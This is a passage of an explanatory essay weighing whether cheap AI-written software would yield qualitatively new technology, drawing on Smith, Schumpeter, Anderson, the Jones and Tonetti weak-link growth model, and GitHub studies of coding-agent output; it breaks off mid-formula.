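# Whether Vastly More Software Would Produce Qualitative Technological Advance

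## What is the question, and what counts as a qualitative advance?

Software is the instructions a computer follows. Until very recently people wrote nearly all of it by hand, and a shortage of programmers kept it expensive. Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps, are changing that. Earlier tools mostly offered to finish the line a programmer was typing. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, reported that in November 2025 he did about 80% of his programming by hand with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. By December, agents did 80%. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes him in *The Fall of the Nerds*, published in the newsletter Noahpinion. Karpathy was estimating his own work and is not a typical programmer, so his figures are better evidence of how fast the change can happen than of how widespread it is.

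If software keeps getting cheaper to write, there will be a great deal more of it. The question is whether that would bring new kinds of technology or only more applications of the kinds people already have. The sceptical answer, called "the abundance objection" here because it has no established name, is that software output may grow enormously without producing much that is new. "Output" can mean lines of code, releases, new applications or the use people make of them, and one of these can grow quickly while another stays flat.

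### The abundance objection

The best-known recent version of the objection is Smith's *How much more software do we really need?*, published on Noahpinion in June 2026. An entrepreneur had told Smith that he ordered his employees to "spend their salary in tokens", the units of text by which AI companies bill, but gave no straight answer when Smith asked what the tokens were producing. Smith saw no rush of new features from Amazon or Meta. He had heard of only one good new app, whereas in the early days of the smartphone he heard of one every couple of weeks. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said of the connection between AI use and useful new features, "That link is not there yet."

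This is thin evidence. Smith says that he is not a software person and could have missed improvements behind the scenes, and he considers a period of wasteful experiment normal for a powerful new technology. His case depends mostly on two explanations for what he saw. The first is that companies may be finding it hard to turn faster work on single tasks into higher output for the firm. The second is that the software industry as we know it may be "a mature industry", like steelmaking or the manufacture of internal combustion engines, which are still enormously important but no longer surprising.

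The free part of Smith (2026), *How Much More Software Do We Really Need?*, stops at that point. The argument about attention comes from the economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the essay with a bullet-point summary of the paid part. In DeLong's summary, Smith argues that nearly everyone who could be online already is and has little attention left to give, so new consumer software mostly displaces old software. Within firms, when coding is very fast, the later steps that people still carry out become the bottleneck. The wording of both points is DeLong's, and he calls Smith "broadly right".

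Together, these claims make a stronger argument than the anecdotes do. A new consumer app competes for hours that people already spend on other apps. New business software speeds up one step in a process, but the other steps still limit how fast the whole process runs. The products that software companies know how to make are already good, so another thousand variations add little. The argument would hold even if AI agents wrote flawless programs for free, because the day would still have 24 hours, and warehouses, regulators and customers would be no faster.

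Economists describe the second of these claims in terms of weak links and substitution. A weak link is a necessary step that limits the whole process no matter how much the other steps improve. *Software's Impact on Productivity*, an essay on Austin Vernon's website, gives the example of a three-step process in which the middle step is the slow one, so a new machine for the last step adds nothing to output. Substitution is the use of one input in place of another, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily this can be done.

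A shop with 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes can sell 100 pairs. A million more left shoes would not let it sell any more, because a left shoe cannot replace a right one. The elasticity of substitution between them is zero, which is one extreme. Butter from two neighbouring dairies is close to the other, since a shopper who cannot get one will take the other. Most inputs lie somewhere between, and the dividing line is an elasticity of 1. Below 1, no amount of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, so unlimited software would raise production only to a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build an account of economic growth on inputs related in this way, and the height of the ceiling has to be calculated.

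The abstract of Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* notes that today's desktop computers give each of us 100 million times more transistors than those of the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. The working-paper version, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that this is because computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

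The illustration supports the claim about productivity very well. It is much weaker support for the claim that nothing new would come, because the same 100 million-fold increase also led to the personal computer, the web and the smartphone. Weak links limit how much an economy gains from one abundant input. Whether that abundance leads to new kinds of technology is a separate question. The shoe example cannot settle it because it assumes that the necessary steps are fixed, and a new kind of technology often works by changing them.

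Smith does not fully hold the objection. In the free part of his essay, he calls it possible, even likely, that major improvements will come in new types of software industry rather than in a better Facebook or Amazon. DeLong's summary lists the candidates as robotics and firms that rebuild their whole way of working around what AI can do. Smith is also not habitually sceptical about demand for programming, since in February 2023 he predicted in *Will AI take away the coding jobs?* (Smith, 2023) that AI tools would increase the number of coders.

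### The reply that demand is far from met

Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, takes the opposite view of demand. In February 2026, investors were selling shares in software companies on the theory that AI would make those companies unnecessary. Sinofsky (2026) replied in *Death of Software. Nah* that "we are nowhere near meeting the demand for what software can do". He published the piece on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. The firm says such posts express their writers' views and not its own, but it invests in technology companies and so has a financial interest in forecasts of high demand for software.

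Sinofsky argues mostly from history. Data centres multiplied as the number of PCs grew from under 100 million to nearly a billion in the run-up to the internet, although forecasters had expected the PC to do away with mainframes and data centres. He also holds that far more processes in work and life remain to be improved by software than have been improved already. He gives no count, and one would be hard to produce, but examples are easy to find. Black (2026), in *More Software*, asks where the apps are for running a childcare business from home or solving the particular problems of the local tyre shop. Black was commenting on a post in which the software engineer Kenton Varda predicted "orders of magnitude more software". Addy Osmani's *The Efficiency Paradox* gives the example of an internal tool that nobody built because it would have taken someone two weeks, and that now takes three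 hours. Osmani adds that every layer that made programming easier, from assembly language to C to Python, led to more software rather than fewer programmers.

I think this is a good answer to the argument from attention, but only to that argument. Software that runs a tyre shop's stockroom or a heating system does not compete with social media for anyone's attention.

 

This decides very little about the larger question. An app for the tyre shop would be useful, but it would be another booking and stock program of a kind that larger firms have used for decades. Even if Black and Osmani are right about every unbuilt tool, the abundance objection stands, because they describe a large unmet demand for more software. Sinofsky goes further in places, expecting new tools that do new things and inventions from "autonomy and robots" that are hard even to imagine. Smith agrees with him on that. They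 disagree about the familiar kinds of software, and neither settles what would make a piece of software new in kind.

### More and different

In a footnote in *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in English in 1934, the economist Joseph Schumpeter limited "development" to changes that an economy cannot reach from its present state by a series of tiny steps. He wrote that you can add as many mail coaches as you like, but "you will never get a railway thereby". A small shop that grows into a department store through many small adjustments does not qualify. Neither does growth in population and wealth, which in his view produces "no qualitatively new phenomena".

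Schumpeter's list of what qualifies as development is too broad here. It includes new goods and new methods of production, but also new markets, new sources of raw material and the making or breaking of a monopoly. The useful part is his idea of a break between the old thing and the new one. He also makes two concessions that bear on software. He writes that growth is often a condition of development, even though it does not create development by itself. He also writes that producers usually start economic change and teach consumers to want the result, which is a reason not to judge future demand for software by what people want now.

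Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, similarly divided inventions into microinventions and macroinventions. He defined microinventions as "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", and macroinventions as radical new ideas without clear precedent (quoted in Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2020, *Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution*). The two depend on each other. Historians now generally explain Britain's faster productivity growth from the early 1820s as the delayed effect of macroinventions from the later eighteenth century, which needed streams of microinventions before they raised productivity across the economy. So "more of the same" can be worth a great deal, provided that something new came first.

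Economic historians dispute where macroinventions come from. Mokyr thought that they came from lucky discovery and did not respond to economic forces. Robert Allen replied that they needed expensive experiments, which nobody would pay for without the prospect of a large return. Nuvolari and his co-authors tested the two views on the 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. They scored each patent by its mentions in the engineering and legal literature of the time and in modern histories of technology, and by the inventor's presence in biographical dictionaries. The top patents did not cluster in time, which is what Mokyr's view would suggest, while the lesser ones followed breakthroughs and moved with the economic cycle. But the top patents also tended to save labour, which fits Allen's view. These scores partly measure fame, and they leave out unpatented inventions. If Allen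 is right about the cost of experiments, cheap programming removes an obstacle to macroinventions wherever the experiment consists mainly of code, but it offers no such direct route if macroinventions depend on luck.

In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg looked at what happens after an invention. They singled out technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, that many industries use, that keep improving, and that prompt inventions in the industries that use them. The last property matters most. A better semiconductor makes research in medical imaging or telephony more productive, and the resulting products enlarge the market for semiconductors. Mokyr's related finding, according to the Nobel Prize's page *Joel Mokyr* (2025), is that innovations can keep following one another only where people have scientific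 explanations of why they work.

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic argument that a change in quantity can become a change in kind. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denies that one can therefore work out the behaviour of large things from that of small ones. Anderson writes that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear," and gives examples of increasing size. An ammonia molecule, which has four atoms, turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of the rate, and a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. In a crystal, the atoms settle into a regular pattern that no small group of them has. In a superconductor, the electrons carry current in a way that physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the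 laws they needed.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to technology. Anderson himself said there may be "no useful parallel" between the simple physical cases and the complex cultural ones. Even in his physical examples, quantity alone does not produce new properties. If chemists synthesise sugar in the ordinary way, they get left-handed and right-handed molecules in equal numbers, and a larger collection of free molecules stays just as balanced. A crystal has new properties because its parts hold one another in fixed relationships. By analogy, a million unrelated programs are like more mail coaches, but a million programs that exchange data and build on each other's results might behave in ways that ten do not. *More Is Different* ends by allowing for both possibilities. Anderson cites Marx on quantitative differences that become qualitative, and then the exchange in which Fitzgerald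 says that the rich are different and Hemingway replies that they have more money.

### A two-part test

A working definition based on these ideas is that a qualitative advance is a technology that does something no quantity of the earlier technology could do, and that further inventions can build on. The first part comes from Schumpeter's railway example. The second is a weaker version of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's requirement, since an invention can lead to others without spreading through the whole economy.

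Neither part is enough alone. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, which no number of slower airliners could do, yet supersonic passenger travel ended with it. Conversely, thousands of programs may build on a library of ready-made code, but the library often does only what their programmers could have written themselves.

Another to-do app fails both parts. It keeps a list, as existing apps do, and nobody will use it to invent anything they couldn't have built with those apps. A million more such apps would fail for the same reasons.

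The spreadsheet is a harder case. The earlier technology was paper, calculators and clerks, and enough clerks could in principle work out any table that a spreadsheet can. But they could not change one assumption and have every dependent figure ready while the person who asked was still thinking about it. Extra clerks would not help much, because each sum has to wait for the one before. It seems reasonable to count such a large gain in speed as a difference in what a technology does, and if so, the spreadsheet passes the first part. It passes the second more easily. Sinofsky recalls bankers who expected a few college kids to run the spreadsheets while they made the deals, but by 1995 bankers were building the models themselves. People who had never programmed were making their own financial tools.

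The web passes both tests. Readers can't click from one document to another if the documents aren't linked, however many there are, and later inventions such as search engines and online shops depend on the web's links and pages. The web is also the closest thing in software to Anderson's crystal, because a billion pages support things that ten could not. But the example also partly supports the abundance objection. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first browser and the first server himself, at CERN in 1990. The invention took a good design and fairly little code, and the quantity that mattered afterwards was mostly the number of pages and readers.

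The two parts of the test also take different lengths of time to judge. Anyone can check fairly soon whether a program does something its predecessors could not, but what others will build on it may take decades to appear. DeLong, in his comments on Smith, observes that nobody in 1890 could have predicted the part electricity would play in the move to mass production. Coding agents have not been in wide use for nearly that long, so the record of 2025 and 2026 can count against them on the first part of the test but provides very little evidence yet on the second.

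## How much would an economy gain from unlimited software?

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited software would raise GDP, the total value of what an economy produces in a year, by about 2% if people kept organising production as they do today. Their figures below come from version 0.4 of their paper, dated March 2026, which carries the warning that "the numbers may change". Version 0.5 followed in May.

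The calculation is short, and it is worth following because nearly every dispute about the 2% is a dispute about one of its assumptions.

### The calculation

Divide everything an economy does into two groups of tasks. Call the output of the software tasks S and the output of all the other tasks N. Total output, Y, depends on both:

Y^(−k) = a·N^(−k) + b·S^(−k), with k = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights a and b reflect each group's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the groups. Jones and Tonetti take σ to be below 1, which makes k positive, so the software term, b·S^(−k), shrinks as S grows.

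The equation is easiest to picture at σ = 0.5, where k is 1 and the equation becomes 1/Y = a/N + b/S. Here 1/Y can be read as the time one job takes. If a job takes 100 hours, 2 of them spent on software, then instant software still leaves 98 hours of work. The same team can do 100/98 as many jobs in the same time, or about 2% more. Computer engineers use the same calculation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program.

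For other values of σ, the size of the software term has to come from data. If markets are competitive, each input earns what it adds to output at the margin, and software's term then makes up the same fraction of the sum as software does of total spending. That fraction is the cost share, s. The other tasks account for the remaining 1 − s. Now let S go to infinity and leave N alone. The software term falls to zero, and the new level of output, Y₁, satisfies

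Y₁^(−k) = a·N^(−k) = (1 − s)·Y^(−k)

which rearranges to

Y₁/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When s is small, the proportional gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1 − σ).

The answer therefore depends on s and σ. Jones and Tonetti put s at 2%. Unlimited software then raises GDP by about 0.7% if σ is 0.25, by 2% if it is 0.5 and by 6% if it is 0.75. In slides for a talk at a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones wrote that we would be "just 2% richer with infinite software", which is the figure for σ = 0.5. The value Jones and Tonetti prefer in their paper is 0.3, which gives a gain of 0.9%.

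The gain has no limit at σ = 1, and it rises very steeply just below that point. It is 20% at σ = 0.9, but at σ = 0.99 the economy becomes more than seven times as large. To get a large gain from a 2% cost share, a critic therefore has to believe that software can replace other inputs with almost no difficulty.

Jones and Tonetti repeat the exercise for cognitive work, meaning anything that a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3 the formula gives 1.5^(3/7) = 1.19, a gain of 19%, though the paper prints 1.18. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) also reports 19%, but for cognitive labour that makes up 50% of inputs. Its author is the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which published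 Jones's essay in its summer 2026 issue. With a share of 50%, the formula gives a gain of 35% at σ = 0.3, and gives 19% only if σ is 0.2.

The gain in GDP for several cost shares is as follows.

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, at 2% of GDP | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Software, if its share were 4% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 4% | 13% |
| Cognitive work, at one third of GDP | 14% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
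| All labour, at two thirds of GDP | 44% | 60% | 200% | 2,600% |

### How easily can software stand in for other things?

Jones and Tonetti infer σ, the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else, from research on capital and labour rather than measuring it. Gechert and colleagues surveyed earlier capital-labour estimates and argue for an average of 0.3, while two more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds on σ because firms respond to cheaper machines partly by giving them new tasks, and σ covers only the substitution that occurs with the division of tasks held fixed.

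This is reasonable but indirect, since software may be easier or harder to substitute than an average task. (The next section discusses an estimate of 0.25 for the steps within software production.) The conclusion is still fairly safe, because even at 0.7, the top of the range in those studies, unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 5%.

Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to information technology. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would respond to each fall in price by buying so many more that spending on computers took up a growing share of the economy. If σ is below 1, that share should shrink. In American private business, the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously throughout.

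The fall is what we would expect if the elasticity is below 1. But computers were getting cheaper in the 1990s too, so if they had been doing a fixed set of jobs, their share of income should have fallen then rather than risen. The most likely explanation for the rise is that firms were finding new uses for computers. Jones and Tonetti's theory allows for this, since in it better machines reduce the share of income that machines earn, but using machines for new tasks increases it.

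Jones's comparison of transistors with productivity also fits a low σ, but it concerns hardware. The programs that ran on that hardware were expensive to write, so software may have been one of the weak links that limited the gains from computers.

### What the formula holds fixed

Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up exercise and label its results "static". The calculation assumes that software becomes unlimited and nothing else in the economy responds.

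This calculation leaves out the people who used to write software, who in practice would find other work. If they and their equipment were just as productive elsewhere, N would rise by about 2%, and the total gain at σ = 0.3 would be 2.9% rather than 0.9%. The difference is much larger for cognitive work, where a third of the economy's resources would become available for everything else and the gain would be 78% rather than 19%. That is an upper limit, since some of these workers would be less productive in other jobs. Still, Jones and Tonetti do count this effect in the historical part of their paper, where automation concentrates labour on the tasks that remain.

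Once the software term is zero, output is proportional to N, so improving everything else by 1% would raise output by 1%. That is more than unlimited software would add at σ = 0.3. The direct gain from more software therefore matters less than whether software can improve warehouses, laboratories, hospitals and building sites. The formula leaves out that effect because it treats them as unchanged.

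GDP is also a poor measure of whether new kinds of technology have appeared. Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's list of what arrived in that time, including electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, none of which seems to have changed the long-run rate. Jones also considers that growth might have slowed without these inventions. In either case, nobody could tell from the growth figures alone when electricity or antibiotics arrived. A gain of 2% from unlimited software would therefore be too small to count as an economic boom, but it would be compatible with a good deal of invention.

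### Where past growth came from

The longer, historical part of Jones and Tonetti's paper gives a reason to care about what new tasks software could do. They estimate how much slower growth would have been if machines had kept improving but had only ever been used for tasks they already performed in 1950. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain, averaged 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Without the spread of machines to new tasks, it would have been about 1 percentage point lower, a reduction of 87%.

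The reason is the same as in the software formula. Machines that keep improving at a fixed list of jobs make those jobs so cheap that further improvement hardly matters. Capital's share of income in private business was 42% in 2023, but it falls to practically zero in the calculation where the list stays fixed.

Replacing a worker with a machine brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, when the task starts to improve at the machine's faster rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

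The 87% is much less certain than it looks. The official accounts record output, wages and capital, but not which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti got that data by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. They call this measurement "heroic". On these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The loss also depends on σ. It is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, which means that productivity would have declined. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that the two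 economists gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.

The general point is easier to believe than the number because it doesn't depend on precise data. If tasks are weak links, endless improvement on a fixed set of them must run into diminishing returns, and sustained growth has to come from somewhere else. Better versions of existing programs are therefore subject to the low ceiling on gains, but software can raise that ceiling by taking over tasks people still do by hand.

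Even so, Jones and Tonetti's account leaves out wholly new activities. They keep the list of tasks constant and require that "each task must be something that has always been done". Farmers have always tilled the soil, and tilling by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor counts as the same task done by a different procedure. A railway fits in as a cheaper way to move goods. It is harder to name the old task that a web search performs in a new way. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, but set it aside because it made the model much more complicated and led to many of the same predictions about growth. That is a sensible choice for economists who study growth, but it means the model can be used to measure how much a qualitative advance raises productivity, not to identify one.

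### Two simulations of the future

To study the long run, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model and let the set of automated tasks grow. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, the extra output pays for more research, and the research produces more ideas. They run two simulations of this loop, which differ mainly in how much faster machines improve than people.

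In the simulation that continues historical patterns, the gap is 3.6 percentage points a year, the same as in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are only 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed at 2%.

The other simulation applies the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points to the entire economy, which assumes that farming and nursing improve as quickly as computers have. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer apply, but it shows that growth in this case has no natural stopping point.

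Which outcome occurs depends on Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of how strongly the loop feeds itself. When Φ is below 1, the loop would run down if left alone, and growth settles at a rate that depends on population growth. When Φ is above 1, each round of improvement sets off a larger one. Φ is about 0.95 in the slow simulation, just below the boundary, and 2.06 in the fast one. Growth in the slow simulation eventually approaches 19% a year, but so slowly that nobody now alive would notice.

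Whether some tasks will always need people matters little for a long time. Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with a small group of tasks that machines never take over, and again with no such group. In the slow simulation, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years and then diverge. If even 3% of tasks stay with people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. The gains are also limited in the static formula, where unlimited output on 95% of tasks would make the economy only 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3. This is why Jones argues that growth cannot take off until machines have removed the vast majority of the weak links.

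Jones and Tonetti offer the two simulations as extremes, and neither is a forecast. The fast one starts with growth at twice the long-run American rate, so it is already wrong about the present. Its growth rate for 2040 is 9.6% in the March paper and 13% in Jones's slides from May. In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak expects at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and the blogger agree that weak links are important, and disagree mostly about how quickly machines will take over new tasks.

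Software has no special role in either simulation. If cheap programming pushes the economy from the slow path towards the fast one, it will do so by making machines improve faster at many tasks, including physical ones.

### Is 2% the right share?

Jones and Tonetti base the 2% on a narrow statistical category, the American publishing industries. These include software companies as well as newspaper and book publishers, and made up less than 1.7% of GDP in 2021. The category leaves out software that organizations write for their own use, which is a great deal of the world's software. When a bank's staff write a program for the bank, for example, the statistics count their work as part of banking.

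So software's true share of the economy is probably higher, but doubling it would only raise the gain at σ = 0.3 from 0.9% to 1.8%. For unlimited software to raise GDP by 10%, software would already have to account for about a fifth of the economy, and no plausible correction for in-house programming brings the share close to that.

Products that do not exist yet are a more serious problem. A cost share records only what people spend on software for the uses they know about. Nobody spent anything on web search in 1985, so a formula based on that year's spending would have assigned it no value. Where software takes over work that people do now, the estimate can be adjusted by counting the cost of that work as part of s. If cheap programming allowed software to absorb tasks that now account for another 10% of costs, s would be 12% and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 6%. The calculation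 for cognitive work is the same adjustment taken much further. A wholly new product has no existing cost to count, so there is no comparable estimate for it.

This objection removes the upper limit on the gain but doesn't show that the gain is large. Jones could fairly reply that computers led to many unforeseen products, yet information technology still earns only about 3% of income in private business. But a small share of income does not mean a small benefit, because when competition drives a price down, most of the benefit goes to the buyers.

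### Can people aim at the weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as a measurement of the past but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect rapid growth from AI. He wrote in March about an earlier version of the paper, but most of his points still apply. His main objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors choose what to work on. If a few tasks were holding back an entire economy, whoever found a way around them would earn an enormous reward.

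Jones's own account supports the part about incentives, since his slides describe weak links as the source of scarcity and therefore as the tasks that earn high returns. But incentives cannot guarantee success. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years since the 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, even though the reward for automating driving was obvious the whole time. Jones and Tonetti mention other weak links that look at least as hard to automate, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Directed effort is a good reason to expect faster progress than in the slow simulation, but the record on self-driving cars suggests that automating a hard physical task takes decades, even with plenty of money.

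Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, a supply of AI labour that grows with investment and does not depend on the size of the population. This is a fairly small change, because Jones and Tonetti already let capital replace people completely at any task it can do more cheaply, and a digital worker is a form of capital that can do unusually many tasks. The disagreement is again about how fast the number of tasks that capital can take over will grow.

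His suggestion about people and machines working together is a bigger change. In the model, either a person or a machine performs each task, and better computers don't make people more productive at the tasks they still do. But if better software lets a nurse care for more patients, it improves the weak link without replacing anyone. In the formula, N goes up, and output rises in proportion. Software could then be worth far more than we would estimate from its cost share, though only to the extent that it makes nurses, builders and technicians more productive.

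Coey also doubts that the rules for producing ideas will stay the same. Jones and Tonetti rely on earlier research estimating that new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. Coey thinks AI may weaken that effect by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose more promising directions. He supports this with anecdotes rather than measurements, and he admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

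### If software includes human thought

So far "software" has meant computer programs, but the economist Jakub Growiec uses the word much more broadly. In his framework, all production combines physical action with instructions for that action. Hardware is whatever performs the action, including human muscles, machines and the computers on which programs run. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, including human thought as well as computer code. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but production requires both hardware and software.

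On this definition, unlimited software would mean that no kind of thinking was scarce. Jones's point that people must still decide which matrix to invert would no longer apply, because making that decision also counts as software. The cost share is also far larger. If it is the third of GDP that Jones and Tonetti assign to cognitive work, the gain is 19% at σ = 0.3. That share is probably too low for Growiec's purposes, because customers pay a plumber partly for knowing what to do. If labour's entire two-thirds share of GDP counted as payment for thought, the gain would be 60%.

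These gains are still finite, because physical action is still scarce. Even with a perfect plan for a bridge, the steel still has to be lifted. But the assumption that everything else stays the same becomes very hard to defend, because thought includes the research that leads to better cranes, stronger steel and cheaper robots. Unlimited thought would therefore raise N, at a pace that depended on how quickly people could test and build the resulting inventions.

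Cheap code would add much less to an economy than unlimited thought. An AI system that writes a warehouse's stock program for free adds to software in the narrow sense, where the likely gain is 1 or 2% of GDP. If the same system also works out what the warehouse should stock and how to rearrange the building, it is taking over broader thinking work, which makes up a much larger share of the economy.

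## What happened to software output once AI agents wrote code?

At the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' functions, the self-contained blocks that make up a program, according to *Who Is Using AI to Code?*. Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions and applied it to more than 30 million contributions to open-source projects in the programming language Python. Going from no AI use to the 29% level was associated with only 3.6% more contributions per quarter. The classifier's mistakes push the 3.6% figure down, so the true effect was probably larger.

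Coding agents came into wide use a few months later. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to see how much of the extra code became finished software. Taking all AI tools together, they estimate that developers recorded 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software.

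### From a line of code to a release

These percentages refer to different stages of the same work. A programmer writes lines of code in files and saves each set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit. The programmer then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version of the project. Each project has its own repository, and a release is a packaged, numbered version for people to use.

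Demirer and colleagues measure projects by counting the different repositories a developer contributes to in a week. The 50% increase therefore means that developers spread their work over more projects, which doesn't necessarily mean they started 50% more.

The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched as Copilot in June 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, which arrived in early 2025, edit several files, run the program and correct their own errors while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents, available from May 2025, carry out a task on a remote computer and submit the result as a pull request. The boundary between the two kinds of agent is blurry because products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

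To find out which developers had started using which AI tools, the economists combined Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use with the public traces that other tools leave. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file with a standard name, so a developer who adds that file to a project has almost certainly started using Claude Code.

### Comparing like with like

Programmers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so simply comparing their activity before and after adoption would overstate the tools' effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and who opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They measured each developer's change in activity from their own earlier average, then subtracted the match's change from the adopter's. The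 main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over.

The year's gap makes sense because, by 2025, a developer with no visible sign of AI use might have been using it privately. Comparing against private users would hide part of the effect.

The event study wasn't a randomised trial, so some of the gain may come from the kind of person who adopts new tools. Two checks suggest that most of it does not. Adopters of Docker, a popular tool for packaging programs that has nothing to do with AI, settled at 23% more commits, against 109% for adopters of interactive agents. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials of autocomplete among 4,867 developers at three companies. Those given access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, which is compatible with the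 event study's figure of 36% more commits for autocomplete. The event study includes no such comparison with randomised trials for agents.

The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates the working paper by Demirer and colleagues, discloses that Demirer and Musolff held postdoctoral positions at Microsoft and now work for it as paid research consultants. These ties matter because Microsoft sells Copilot, and particularly because outsiders cannot recheck the confidential data. But the results are hardly favorable to the company, since GitHub's own interactive agent raised releases by 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

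### How the gains shrank

The table below shows the estimated increase at each stage. The last row is the sum of the three rows above it, and its rounded values are the paper's headline figures.

| Tool | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
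| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |
| All three | 1,628% | 290% | 179% | 148% | 53% | 30% |

Interactive agents on their own led people to change more than eight times as many lines of code and release 20% more software. Some of those lines are padding, since agents write wordier code than people do. But padding cannot explain the rest of the pattern, because a commit or a release counts once regardless of length.

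The totals in the last row don't describe any actual group of developers, because they combine autocomplete figures from people who adopted it in 2022 with agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The 180% increase in commits also includes the work of autonomous agents, while the 30% increase in releases does not, because those agents cannot publish releases themselves. Without autonomous agents, the gap is still large, with commits up 145% and releases up 30%.

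These figures are also averages of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 50 to 100. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who write most of the code. Total output therefore rose by less than these averages.

The figure for releases has a bias that probably runs in the other direction. A percentage change needs a starting point above zero, so the calculation leaves out everyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool, and only about 12% of the agent adopters remain. This excludes people whose first release was possible only because of an agent, who are an important part of the case for expecting more from cheap software.

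The effect appears to be growing. Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first weeks, the increase in commits was fairly steady until late November 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. These developers had already used the tool for months, so the better model is a more likely cause than practice.

Activity across GitHub is consistent with this pattern. Merged pull requests and new repositories grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024. Both rose above that trend in early 2025, pull requests by more than repositories.

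### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as checking, coordinating and deciding. Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while the effort available at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

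G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

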